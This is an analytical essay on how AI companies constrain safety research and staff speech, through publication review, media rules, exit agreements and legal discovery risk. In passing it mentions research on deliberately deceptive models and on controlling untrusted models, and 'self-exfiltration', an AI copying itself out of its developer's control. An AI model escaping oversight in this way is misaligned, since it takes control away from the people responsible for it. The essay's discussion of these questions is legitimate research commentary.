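The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper was about whether it should be published at all. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, surveyed the problems with large language models, including their energy use, the bias in their training text and how easily their output can fool people. Google was building such models into its search engine.

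Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on October 7, and it was approved a day later, according to Vice. In November a senior manager told her to retract it by the 27th. On December 2 she said Google had forced her out. Google said she had threatened to resign unless it met certain conditions, and that it had accepted her resignation.

Dean said he rejected the paper because its authors had allowed one day for review instead of two weeks and had ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. He later added that it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". An employee group disputed the claim about review time with data on how internal reviews were handled in practice. On the claim about missing research, MIT Technology Review obtained a draft and found 128 references, including several to work on shrinking models and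 measuring their bias. Emily Bender, a co-author at the University of Washington, was open to adding more. Gebru defended the energy citation.

Even if Dean was right on every point of fact, ordering a withdrawal was out of proportion to the paper's faults. An author can fix a missing citation or an outdated number in an afternoon, and the conference's referees had not yet read the paper. The order suggests that somebody objected to the paper's message, though Google may also have wanted to enforce its deadline.

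By Gebru's account, the feedback came late and anonymously. Gebru had told the policy and public relations staff about the paper before writing it, and in two months heard nothing from them except requests for updates. After the order to retract, Gebru learned that a manager could read out the criticisms from a "privileged and confidential" document, but could not find out who had written them. Gebru made identifying the people consulted a condition, which Google refused to meet.

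The paper came out anyway in early 2021. By then the attempt to stop it had made it famous, and nearly 2,700 Google employees had signed a letter supporting Gebru. Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with no mention of Google. She said through a lawyer that the company had ordered her name removed.

Google promised reforms. Dean told staff that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and, according to NDTV, promised a single process in which everyone would know who was accountable at each step. A new questionnaire would sort papers by risk so that most could skip the extra vetting. Both changes were sensible, but neither would have stopped reviewers from changing how a paper worded its results.

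### Delay at Google DeepMind and Meta

By 2025 the companies had more to lose from publishing. Google DeepMind's tighter publication rules, including a six-month wait for "strategic" papers, were meant to preserve a competitive edge, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). According to a summary on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind responded that researchers waste less effort because they now learn early which work they can publish, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

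An early answer helps researchers, but it also means a company can refuse a paper before it is written, which leaves less evidence. A total in the hundreds doesn't show how a particular kind of paper is treated.

Delaying a paper does less harm than rewording it, because the finding eventually comes out intact, but six months is a long time in this field. If a developer replaces its main model twice a year, a paper about a weakness in the current model will come out just as the next model does. In the meantime, other developers will have been building on a method that the authors already knew was faulty.

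Meta made a similar change the same year. Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that the company's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) had to put its papers through additional review. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, considered stepping down in September, partly over the appointment of another chief scientist. Heise's *FAIR* quoted a Meta spokesperson's reply that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". That could be true even if the extra review leads people to write fewer papers.

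### Departures from OpenAI

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left the company in October 2024. The team advised on how well prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its staff elsewhere. Brundage left partly because OpenAI's prominence, and the many angles from which it reviewed its output, made it hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. He also wanted more freedom to work on problems that affect the whole industry.

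Brundage was complaining about the cumulative effect of review from many angles. He didn't accuse anyone of burying a particular result, and each angle may have been reasonable, but together they were part of why the company lost its head of policy research.

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing research on AI's harm to the economy, such as the jobs it might replace, and that at least two members of its economic research team had quit. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises the story. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September and now works at METR. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI said it had only expanded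 the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

Cunningham's message is the best evidence from WIRED's four sources because it was written for colleagues who could have contradicted it. But these accounts don't identify a specific paper that OpenAI refused to release, along with its finding and the reason for refusal. The reporting line is easier to assess. The team's head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert on damage control. Under Chatterji, the team published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That figure may well be right, but readers have less reason to trust it if the same office would have to approve a finding about lost jobs.

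### Counting papers that nobody published

These cases do not show how often review changes or stops a safety paper. In 2020, reporters found three reworded papers at Google, which published more than 200 papers on developing AI responsibly that year. That is about 1.5 per cent, but reporters could count only the cases they were told about.

An unpublished paper usually has no title or date that an outsider could look up. Some papers are never even drafted, because a researcher who has sat through one long review picks an easier subject next time. The published papers can also mislead. If a company finishes 100 safety studies, half of them reassuring and half alarming, and its reviewers release 80 per cent of the reassuring ones and 40 per cent of the alarming ones, the public sees 40 reassuring papers and 20 alarming ones. A company that finished only those 60 studies and released them all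 would have the same public record.

The most careful attempt to map this research is a 2024 review by Delaney and colleagues. They collected safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, by reading the companies' websites and searching a preprint server for papers whose first author worked at one of them. They found 80 papers and sorted them by approach. Of these, 31 were about improving the use of human feedback, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. Only one involved deliberately building a small deceptive or otherwise misbehaving model to study it, and none was about controlling a model its developer can't trust.

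A zero in a count of published safety research could mean that nobody did the work or that nobody released it. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and tried to compensate by considering how much each kind of research would help each company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. A company that publishes little on a topic it has strong reasons to study may well be doing the work privately, but if its reasons are weak, it probably isn't doing the work. They expected three areas to stay neglected without outside funding: models deliberately made to misbehave, interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design.

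This is a reasonable way to decide where to send research grants, but it provides little evidence about suppression. A company's incentive to do a study can conflict with its incentive to publish the result, because a company that wants a safer product has good reason to look for flaws but much less reason to announce them. Even the published papers were hard to count, because an error in the team's code caused the first version of the review to miss some.

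Newer figures cover more companies but include less about safety. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues studied all 317 AI companies that had been privately valued at more than $1 billion at some point up to 2025. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports that more than half had never produced a paper with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the citations in the data, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers.

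Those numbers measure how few people at these companies write papers, not how many papers the companies block. Most employees of a software company would never write one. The study also left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now publish much of their research. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argued that the venue matters less than whether a company releases enough code and data for others to check the result. Outside researchers can fill some of the gap, but Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly sought control over what they publish too (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

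### What review is good for

Researchers make mistakes, and they have an incentive to report striking results, which help their careers, and alarming results about famous companies, which get attention. If the energy figure in Gebru's paper was wrong by a factor of a hundred, an internal reader who knew Google's data centres was the right person to notice.

Internal review matters most for hazardous information, because no one can take back a working attack once it is public. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish, unlike some work on defences. A journal's referees can't keep hazardous information inside the company, because the draft has already left when they get it. They can catch errors, however, so internal reviewers have good reason to be strict about hazards and more relaxed about an incomplete literature review.

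Reviewers should also watch for capability gains presented as safety work. A team might develop a method that makes a model check its own reasoning, and describe it as a way to make the model more honest. If the method also makes the model much better at planning cyberattacks, other developers will adopt it for its performance, and the paper shouldn't get through review faster because it has "safety" in its title. A reviewer can ask the team to measure both effects and report them together.

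### Telling the edits apart

Suppose a paper reports that a company's filter against dangerous requests fails 12 times in 100 against a new kind of attack. One way to judge an edit to the paper is to ask whether an informed reader would estimate the danger to be the same from the edited version as from the draft.

| Edit | Effect on a reader's estimate | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the text of the attack and keep the 12 per cent | None | Justified |
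| Change "violates privacy law" to "may violate privacy law" | None, if the law is unsettled | Justified |
| Change "dangers" to "considerations" | Somewhat lower | Unjustified |
| Change "12 times in 100" to "in some cases" | Lower and vaguer | Unjustified |
| Change the product's name to "a commercial model" | Same danger, but its users don't know they face it | Needs a specific reason |
| Delete the result | The danger disappears from view | Needs a very strong reason |

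If the attack text is removed, other researchers can no longer repeat the experiment and have to take the 12 per cent figure on trust. The authors should at least say that they removed something and why. A company could also give the details privately to a few people who can check them.

Authors find it harder to contest changes to single words, because fighting over "risks" and "dangers" looks petty, and most will give way. Twenty such changes can make a warning read like a progress report. Beth Barnes of METR told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that communications staff ask for a more optimistic tone. That is one person's view, and nobody has measured how common such requests are, but it matches what the Google manager wrote in 2020.

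### Rules for papers

Safety findings need a separate review route with fewer reviewers. One could check for hazards and another for trade secrets, private data and contractual duties, both within a fixed time such as ten working days. If they miss the deadline, a named senior person should decide whether to release the paper. Automatic release would be too risky, since the late reviewer may be the one checking for hazards. Communications staff would see the paper in time to prepare for questions but couldn't block it. Authors would have an incentive to call everything a safety finding, so the route should be open only to papers whose main result changes an estimate of danger. A paper that also improves a model's abilities should go through ordinary review.

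Reviewers should give a written reason for every change they require, tied to a particular passage, such as "line 40 contains a working attack" rather than "this feels negative". Gebru could hardly answer objections that a manager read aloud from a document by unknown critics. Google's refusal to name everyone it had consulted had some merit, because people criticise a colleague's work more frankly in private, and journals keep their referees anonymous for the same reason. But journals send authors the referees' comments. A company could do that too, and name one person responsible for the decision. Lawyers may worry about creating such records, but the records would let a company check whether its reviewers treat alarming and reassuring papers alike.

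Authors should be free to take their names off a version they no longer believe. This gives them some leverage, because people are likely to ask why a paper lost its lead author just before publication. The company should not make that choice for them. According to NDTV, Gebru said that Google had demanded either a retraction or the removal of its employees' names. Removing the names would have protected the company from association with the paper and deprived the researchers of credit. A company that disagrees with a paper can ask for a statement that the views are the authors' own.

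Finally, nobody outside the research team should edit the tone of a result, including in the abstract, which is all that many readers see. Reviewers could still correct false statements, and the communications department could write the company's own announcement in whatever tone it liked. If managers think a paper ignores the progress they have made, they can publish a signed reply next to it. Dean could have published a reply citing the newer research on energy and bias, and readers could have compared it with the paper.

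## What staff may say while employed and after they leave

Reviewers can't edit a conversation as they can a paper before its release, so AI companies control what staff say mainly by deciding who may talk to outsiders and by disciplining people who break the rules. Neither method works once someone has left, and any control the company keeps after that has to come from a contract.

### Rules for current staff

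Staff at a large company usually need the communications department's permission to talk to a journalist on the record or go on a podcast. In an online discussion in 2025, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind guessed that employees with alarming opinions can get this permission, but only if the company trusts them not to voice those opinions in a way that gives a reporter a damaging headline. Jargon helps employees avoid this. For example, they can use "self-exfiltration" to describe an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control, which would make a worse headline than "escape the data center".

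Communications departments also often demand edit rights over a podcast, so they can have passages cut before release. Hosts have a reason to agree, because a company they annoy may not let them interview its other employees. Employees who cause trouble stop getting permission to appear on podcasts.

Many people add a disclaimer that their opinions are their own, which makes it harder to pass off a personal view as the company's position. The disclaimer suits social media, where the researcher thought an inflammatory post would matter much less than an unauthorised interview. It doesn't change what the person has promised to keep secret, such as a training method.

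Rules against leaks forbid staff to pass internal information to outsiders without approval, whatever the setting. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI described leaking such information as the one red line, in a June 2024 post that the blogger Zvi reproduced in *OpenAI #8*. By Achiam's account, safety staff had always been free to voice worries about AI in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. Achiam was objecting to the "Right to Warn" letter, in which current and former AI company staff asked for protection when they raise concerns about risk. Zvi doubted that there was only one red line, because OpenAI's employees don't talk in public as if they were free to say anything that isn't confidential. That doubt seems fair, since an employee takes less risk by voicing worries about AI in general than about the employer's next product.

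### Careful silence on podcasts

The DeepMind researcher was replying to critics of these limits. Ishual and Bagiński had written in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that many people who join AI companies to work on safety think privately that the race to build more powerful systems is unacceptably dangerous, and would prefer a ban. They urged these people to say so publicly.

The researcher's policy in interviews was to say only true things, be careful with the more provocative ones, and avoid subjects on which they couldn't say anything worthwhile. People in most industries would regard this as ordinary professional conduct, and audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company isn't being completely frank. The researcher admitted that some viewers of a recent interview might draw the wrong conclusions, and called that a real drawback. But media appearances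 were a small part of the job. Research and persuading the company to use safer techniques mattered more, and the researcher didn't want to lose that influence.

One critic replied that podcast listeners hear plenty of cheerful optimism from safety researchers but none of the horror that a serious chance of human extinction deserves, so they come away thinking the scientists have things under control. The critic said a friendly aside at the start or end would be enough, saying that the whole situation is crazy and stopping would be better. Heads of AI companies and Nobel laureates already say similar things. The critic thought researchers who believe this but aren't allowed to say it should consider leaving and giving the ban as their reason.

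The critic is right that listeners will draw conclusions from what researchers don't say. Suppose someone hears interviews with 20 safety researchers, none of whom says that AI development should stop. If half of all safety researchers thought so and spoke freely, the chance of this would be about one in a million, so the listener will reasonably conclude that few of them think so. But if half think so and only one in 20 of those will say it on air, the chance is 60 per cent, and the listener can learn almost nothing from the interviews about what researchers believe. The advice not to read much into silence is sound, but it only helps people who know about media permission and edit rights. A podcast could tell listeners at the start that the guest's employer had the right to cut passages.

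Not every publicly silent researcher is hiding support for a ban, though. One person who replied to *Safety researchers should take a public stance* favoured a ban or pause and had said so in many conversations, but couldn't remember ever writing it publicly. Another didn't think that a ban was the best plan, or that ignorance of researchers' views was a major obstacle to getting one.

The researcher and the critic were partly answering different questions. The researcher was asking whether the company behaved reasonably, and the critic whether the public ended up misled, and both can be true. They also disagreed about what a strict media policy reveals. The researcher thought it revealed little, because the people who approve interviews have almost nothing to do with the people who make safety decisions. The critic thought a company that withdrew permission over one honest aside would probably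 be keeping its safety researchers for appearances, and that those researchers should doubt how much influence they had.

The critic suggested that, as a test, a researcher could make the aside and, if warned, appeal to someone senior and explain why this differs from airing a political opinion at work. The first warning might just be bureaucratic habit, but the answer to the appeal would be a deliberate decision. The test suits a well-known researcher whom the company would hate to lose. A junior one would probably face a ban on media appearances rather than dismissal, since the DeepMind researcher thought that only repeatedly defying instructions on prominent shows might get someone fired.

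### Rules that everybody breaks

Leaks carry heavier penalties. HR can issue a formal warning, which makes the next offence more serious, or search an employee's messages and dismiss the employee. Most of OpenAI's staff are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without showing a good reason, and they could lose valuable future payouts, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) observed.

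Companies have a legitimate reason to write broad confidentiality rules, because they can lose trade-secret protection if the rules are too loose. The exit agreement that OpenAI (2024) gave departing staff, for example, defined proprietary information to include the company's strategies, forecasts, staffing, practices and even "philosophies". An employee who tells a friend at another company that the safety team is understaffed has arguably broken such a rule.

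Suppose an employee sends 500 messages a year to people outside the company, and each has a 1 per cent chance of technically breaching the rules. The chance of at least one breach is more than 99 per cent. If nearly everyone has broken the rules, whoever chooses which employee's records to search is also choosing whom to punish. The company can punish a critic for a real breach while ignoring the same breach by everyone else.

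In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), Beth Barnes of METR drew on experience of AI companies to list several informal ways a company can make life harder for critics, including enforcing confidentiality policies more strictly against them. An HR department that wants to avoid this should open an investigation because it suspects a leak, rather than because a person has annoyed somebody. It should also record how it handled similar breaches, so that anyone facing dismissal can compare their treatment.

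### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, but it wasn't clear what they were accused of leaking.

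Aschenbrenner gave his side to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June. He said that in 2023 he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and had sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said people at OpenAI did this all the time, and that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document linked to internal slides, but the link didn't work for outsiders. When he asked what in the document was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He didn't think the dates were sensitive, because OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for his team.

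Aschenbrenner thought he had been fired over a different document, an internal memo in which he called the company's protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". After a major security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and HR gave him a formal warning for doing so. Later a lawyer asked him about his views on AI, his loyalty to the company, and what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The company searched his digital records and found the brainstorming document. According to Aschenbrenner, the company told him that the memo was the reason it was firing him instead of giving him another warning. It also complained that he had discussed policy with someone at a think tank and hadn't at first remembered who had received the document.

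OpenAI disputes this. According to Goldman's (2025) Fortune profile of Aschenbrenner, the official reason for his departure was the leak. A spokesperson said the security concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims.

Both accounts could be literally true. If a company dismisses people for a second offence, it can say that the leak caused the dismissal, even though the leak alone would have led only to a warning. The fairness of the dismissal then depends heavily on whether the first warning was fair. Directors oversee the company, so sending them a memo about its security is hardly a leak. Managers may dislike an employee going over their heads, and Aschenbrenner admitted that he could have been more diplomatic, but neither is a good reason for a formal warning when the memo concerns the theft of the company's models.

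Outsiders can't settle the rest without seeing the document and the HR file and knowing what happened to colleagues who shared similar drafts. If dozens of people did the same thing and kept their jobs, OpenAI punished Aschenbrenner selectively, but its explanation is much more credible if he was the only one. Izmailov's case might offer a comparison, but the public doesn't know what he supposedly shared either. Two people also told Goldman that they had overheard Aschenbrenner telling another company's chief executive how many AI chips OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and the executive both deny it, and this wasn't the leak OpenAI fired him for.

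### OpenAI's exit agreement

Aschenbrenner turned down close to $1 million in equity because he would have had to sign OpenAI's exit agreement to get it. He left just before his first equity was due to vest (become his to keep), so the company was offering him something he did not yet own. Other departing staff had to sign to keep equity that had already vested. Staff at private technology companies often receive most of their pay in equity, and they think of vested equity much as they think of salary they have already been paid.

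When staff joined, their equity documents required them to sign a release of claims within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested equity. Few worried about this requirement, since a general release is normally just a promise not to sue over past events. When they resigned, they received a letter repeating the deadline, along with a contract headed "General Release". The contract included the promise not to sue, but also terms that few would have expected.

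| Part of the agreement | What it did |
|---|---|
| Non-disparagement | Barred derogatory statements likely to harm OpenAI's reputation, with no end date and no exception for true ones |
| Secrecy | Barred people from revealing the terms to anyone but a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant or close relative |
| Penalties | Made them liable for all damages, and let OpenAI take back the equity and recover its legal costs |
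| What they got in return | Permission to keep their vested equity |

OpenAI also gave some people much less than 60 days. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and the company resisted when staff asked for more time to find a lawyer. One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. The company then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead warned that he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff can sell their equity for cash. Equity is worth little to an owner who can't sell it, but OpenAI could still truthfully say it had never taken any back.

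Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. He told the company that he considered the policy unethical, and it accepted his decision. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to talk about the terms.

The news site Vox exposed the agreements on 17 May 2024, reporting that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Altman apologised the next day, saying that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

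Vox then published documents that made the apologies harder to accept. Kwon had signed the exit letter with the 60-day deadline, and Altman had signed papers in April 2023 that gave the company sweeping powers over former employees' equity. Altman may have signed them without reading them, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew about those powers. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its rival Anthropic, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the company's practices and his part in them. Markov made the accusation in a declaration filed during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

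When a former employee challenged the first threat, someone at OpenAI had to think of the second one and write it in an email. Habit doesn't explain that, though it could explain a harsh template that nobody had reconsidered since 2019.

On 23 May OpenAI gave way and told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles (2024). It also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of past employees from such terms. The release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

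In its emails, OpenAI released some people from the clause but told others only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. The contract could be changed only by a document signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email was unclear. OpenAI gave one person who had worked there in 2017 permission to criticise the company, but not to reveal that such criticism had ever been forbidden. This person kept quiet until HR agreed in writing that the old clause was no longer a secret.

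That story complicates the best attempt to count who was still silent, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. It estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. It asked anyone who was free to criticise OpenAI to say so, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. But some of them may have been free to criticise the company and unsure whether they could say so. Later that summer, US senators asked OpenAI to give up its power to exclude critics from tender offers. OpenAI repeated that it wouldn't cancel vested equity, which didn't address their request.

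The clause may never have been enforceable. *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* argued that contract law generally doesn't allow surprises, and that a company can't add a lifelong ban on criticism to a "general release" without offering something new in return. But even a clause that would probably fail in court can keep people quiet, because they have to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled. Someone with $2 million in vested equity who sees a 5 per cent chance of losing it by speaking faces an expected loss of $100,000, plus legal bills, and earns nothing in return.

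### What the clause added

In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Filan mentions that Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. Barnes signed the release on leaving OpenAI, but reports never having thought that the company could take back equity and having assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. If the agreement had any effect, Barnes says, it was because Barnes wanted a reputation for keeping promises, since METR needs AI companies to trust it with confidential information.

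Most of the coverage missed Barnes's point that the non-disparagement clause added a restriction only on criticism based on public information. Staff had already signed confidentiality agreements, which covered anything they saw inside the company.

| What a former employee wants to say | Confidentiality agreement | Non-disparagement clause |
|---|---|---|
| "I saw managers skip a safety test they had promised." | Forbids it | Forbids it |
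| "Their own published report leaves out the test they promised, and that is reckless." | Allows it | Forbids it |
| "Their latest safety paper is excellent." | Allows it | Allows it |

When OpenAI dropped the clause, its former staff became free to make the second statement. They still can't make the first, which outsiders most need to hear. Even so, the clause did real damage. Former employees understand public documents better than most readers do, and many now work in AI policy or model testing. If one of these experts says nothing about a weak safety report, readers will probably assume that the expert found nothing wrong with it.

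Some people doubted that the clause had constrained such experts much. One reply argued that people in policy and safety testing already avoid criticising particular companies so as not to seem partisan. Barnes also mentioned wanting to be a neutral researcher, not a campaigner. This wish to stay neutral probably explains a lot of the silence, but it strengthens the case for scrapping the clause, because on the rare occasions when a neutral expert criticises a company, the public should know that no contract has shaped the criticism.

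### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements, though on better terms. Nanda published the text of one from 2022 in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, having signed it after six months at the company. Anthropic paid Nanda cash to sign and paid for an independent lawyer. Each side promised not to disparage the other. The clause still let Nanda make disclosures protected by British whistleblowing law, and report crimes to the police and regulatory breaches to the relevant authority. Both sides had to keep the agreement's existence confidential.

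In mid-2024 an Anthropic co-founder said the company had never tied these agreements to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, but had since decided that this conflicted with its mission and had begun removing them on 1 June. The co-founder said that anyone who had signed one could now say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the agreements against people raising safety concerns. The co-founder also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A critic who had seen agreements that plainly forbade this said that calling them "unclear" was a straightforward lie. Nanda's agreement also plainly forbade it, and Anthropic released Nanda from the agreement on request.

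A non-disparagement agreement can be a legitimate way to settle a bitter dispute between a company and an employee. The employee may want the company to promise not to criticize them to future employers, and may accept money to make a similar promise in return. The agreement is fair if both sides negotiate it, the company pays money it didn't already owe, and the employee can tell people about the agreement. Most employees leave without a dispute, so a company that gives the same agreement to everyone who leaves isn't using it to settle one.

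According to Transformer, Meta did enforce its contract with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook. An arbitration clause barred her from promoting her critical memoir, *Careless People*, and the restriction still applied in late 2025. At a public event in London, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook and gestured to the other speaker to answer.

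An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. OpenAI's exit agreement also had one. It split the cost of arbitration equally between the two sides and, unless the law forbade it, made the loser pay the winner's legal fees. A company can afford these costs far more easily than an individual can. Wynn-Williams's book was about a social media company, not the safety of AI models, but a former AI researcher with a similar contract could also publish allegations and then be unable to answer questions about them, despite being the person best able to explain them.

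### Clauses that leave room for warnings

US law limits what confidentiality agreements can do. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court filings made under seal. Employers must give notice of this immunity in contracts that deal with confidential information. An employer that doesn't can still sue an employee under the Act, but can't recover the extra damages for wilful theft or its legal fees.

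The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has a rule against impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to it. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule, and the SEC has often argued that a contract breaks it merely by lacking an explicit exception for such reports. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements lacked this exception, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to the authorities, and made staff give up rewards for reporting. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from going to regulators.

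OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement partly supports each side. One paragraph let departing employees give information to any state or federal agency, but made them waive any money the agency might recover on their behalf. Another, several pages later, forbade them to disclose proprietary information without the chief operating officer's written consent. A lawyer could reconcile these provisions, but an anxious former employee with a week to sign might well have concluded that the agreement forbade talking to a regulator.

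California went further with SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Transformer noted that it covers fewer kinds of worker than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

A defective clause can be very short:

> You will never criticise the Company, disclose its information, or reveal this agreement.

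A repaired one takes more words:

> You will keep the Company's trade secrets and other people's private data confidential. You may criticise the Company and show this agreement to anyone. You may give any information to a government agency without telling the Company, and keep any reward. You are not liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, or for disclosing one in a court filing under seal.

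The revised clause still protects training methods and customer records. It puts the exceptions next to the prohibition, where a worried person will look for them. It also permits criticism outright, so nobody has to guess whether a true statement counts as disparagement.

Even the repaired clause would mostly help people who want to talk to the authorities. The federal immunity applies only to suspected violations of law, and a company can do something dangerous with an AI model without breaking the law. A former employee who saw managers skip a promised test still couldn't safely tell the public if the company treated its testing records as a trade secret. The company could solve this by attaching a short list of facts that staff may always confirm, such as whether it ran the tests it had announced and finished them before release. A company that had kept its promises would have no reason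 to omit these facts.

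## Writing risks down when the record can be used in court

A company can confirm that it ran a safety test only if somebody wrote the result down. Lawyers worry about such records because a plaintiff may read them to a jury. Staff who come to share this worry may tone down their warnings, address them to a lawyer who doesn't need them, or not write them at all.

### How a warning becomes evidence

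Suppose a tester at an AI company runs 200 conversations with a new chatbot, each time posing as a 14-year-old who asks about self-harm. The chatbot gives dangerous answers in 12 of them. The tester emails the product team: "This will hurt a child if we launch it as it is." The company launches it anyway, a child is hurt, and the family sues. The company has to hand over the email in discovery.

The family will probably claim negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Whether the company's care was reasonable depends heavily on what it knew or should have known. The family can use the email to show that the company knew about the fault and roughly how often it occurred. Without that evidence, the company could argue that nobody foresaw the danger. In many American states, a jury can add punitive damages if a company knowingly disregarded a serious danger.

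A record is damaging in court when it shows that a company knew of a danger and did not respond. The same email would have helped if the company had fixed the chatbot first, because its lawyers could then have shown that testers looked for dangers and that managers acted on what the testers found.

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when an outsider checks whether an AI company is following its safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. If the review reveals that the company knew of a potential harm and didn't respond appropriately, it may help to establish negligence in a later lawsuit. They list this legal risk as one reason employees might withhold or alter what they tell a reviewer, along with fear of retaliation, worry about breaching a confidentiality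 agreement, and doubt that speaking up will change anything. Their argument rests on the law and on research in other industries, and they didn't measure how often AI company staff censor themselves.

A tester who chooses to report faults by email can't control whether the company acts on the report. If the tester reports ten faults and the product team has time to fix three, the record of the other seven could be used as evidence against the company. A tester who understands this may write only that "some responses could benefit from further review". That wording is unlikely to hurt the company in court, but it also gives the product team no reason to delay the launch.

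A written safety warning can lose a company money even when it benefits the public, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an unfixed fault would cause $5 million of harm on average, and a blunt written warning raises the chance of a fix from 50 to 70 per cent. The warning then prevents $1 million of expected harm. If the company bears 5 per cent of such harm, it saves $50,000. But there is still a 30 per cent chance that nobody fixes the fault. If one unfixed fault in ten leads to a lawsuit that reaches discovery, and the warning adds $10 million to what the company pays, the warning costs the company $300,000 on average (0.3 × 0.1 × $10 million). Overall, the company loses $250,000 on average by having the warning in writing, although the public gains far more than that.

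The whole $300,000 comes from cases in which the company is warned about the fault and doesn't fix it. Most of the money would go to injured people, so the company's loss would not be a waste. A company that reliably fixed the faults its testers reported would face little legal risk from their emails.

### Google's training on careful writing

Courts have examined Google's handling of internal messages in unusual detail. The Justice Department (2022) alleged in an antitrust case that Google had spent almost a decade training employees to use legal privilege to hide ordinary business messages. Google called the practice "Communicate with Care". According to the department, employees learned to add a lawyer, a privilege label and a generic request for advice to any sensitive email. The lawyer never replied to some of the emails that Google withheld.

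That was one side's allegation, but judges later described much the same training. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, Judge Donato found in a 2023 ruling about Google's app store that the company gave staff specific strategies for making their emails privileged, such as copying in lawyers and adding labels. Courthouse News reported that lawyers often taught the sessions. Some of the advice was harmless, such as "Avoid Communicating When Angry or Tired".

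Google also typically deleted internal chats after 24 hours. It kept doing so after the app store litigation began, and left employees to decide which messages to preserve. When plaintiffs in the search case accused Google of destroying evidence, it responded that it had told the relevant staff not to discuss the case's subjects on chat and to save any messages about them, according to another Sidley summary.

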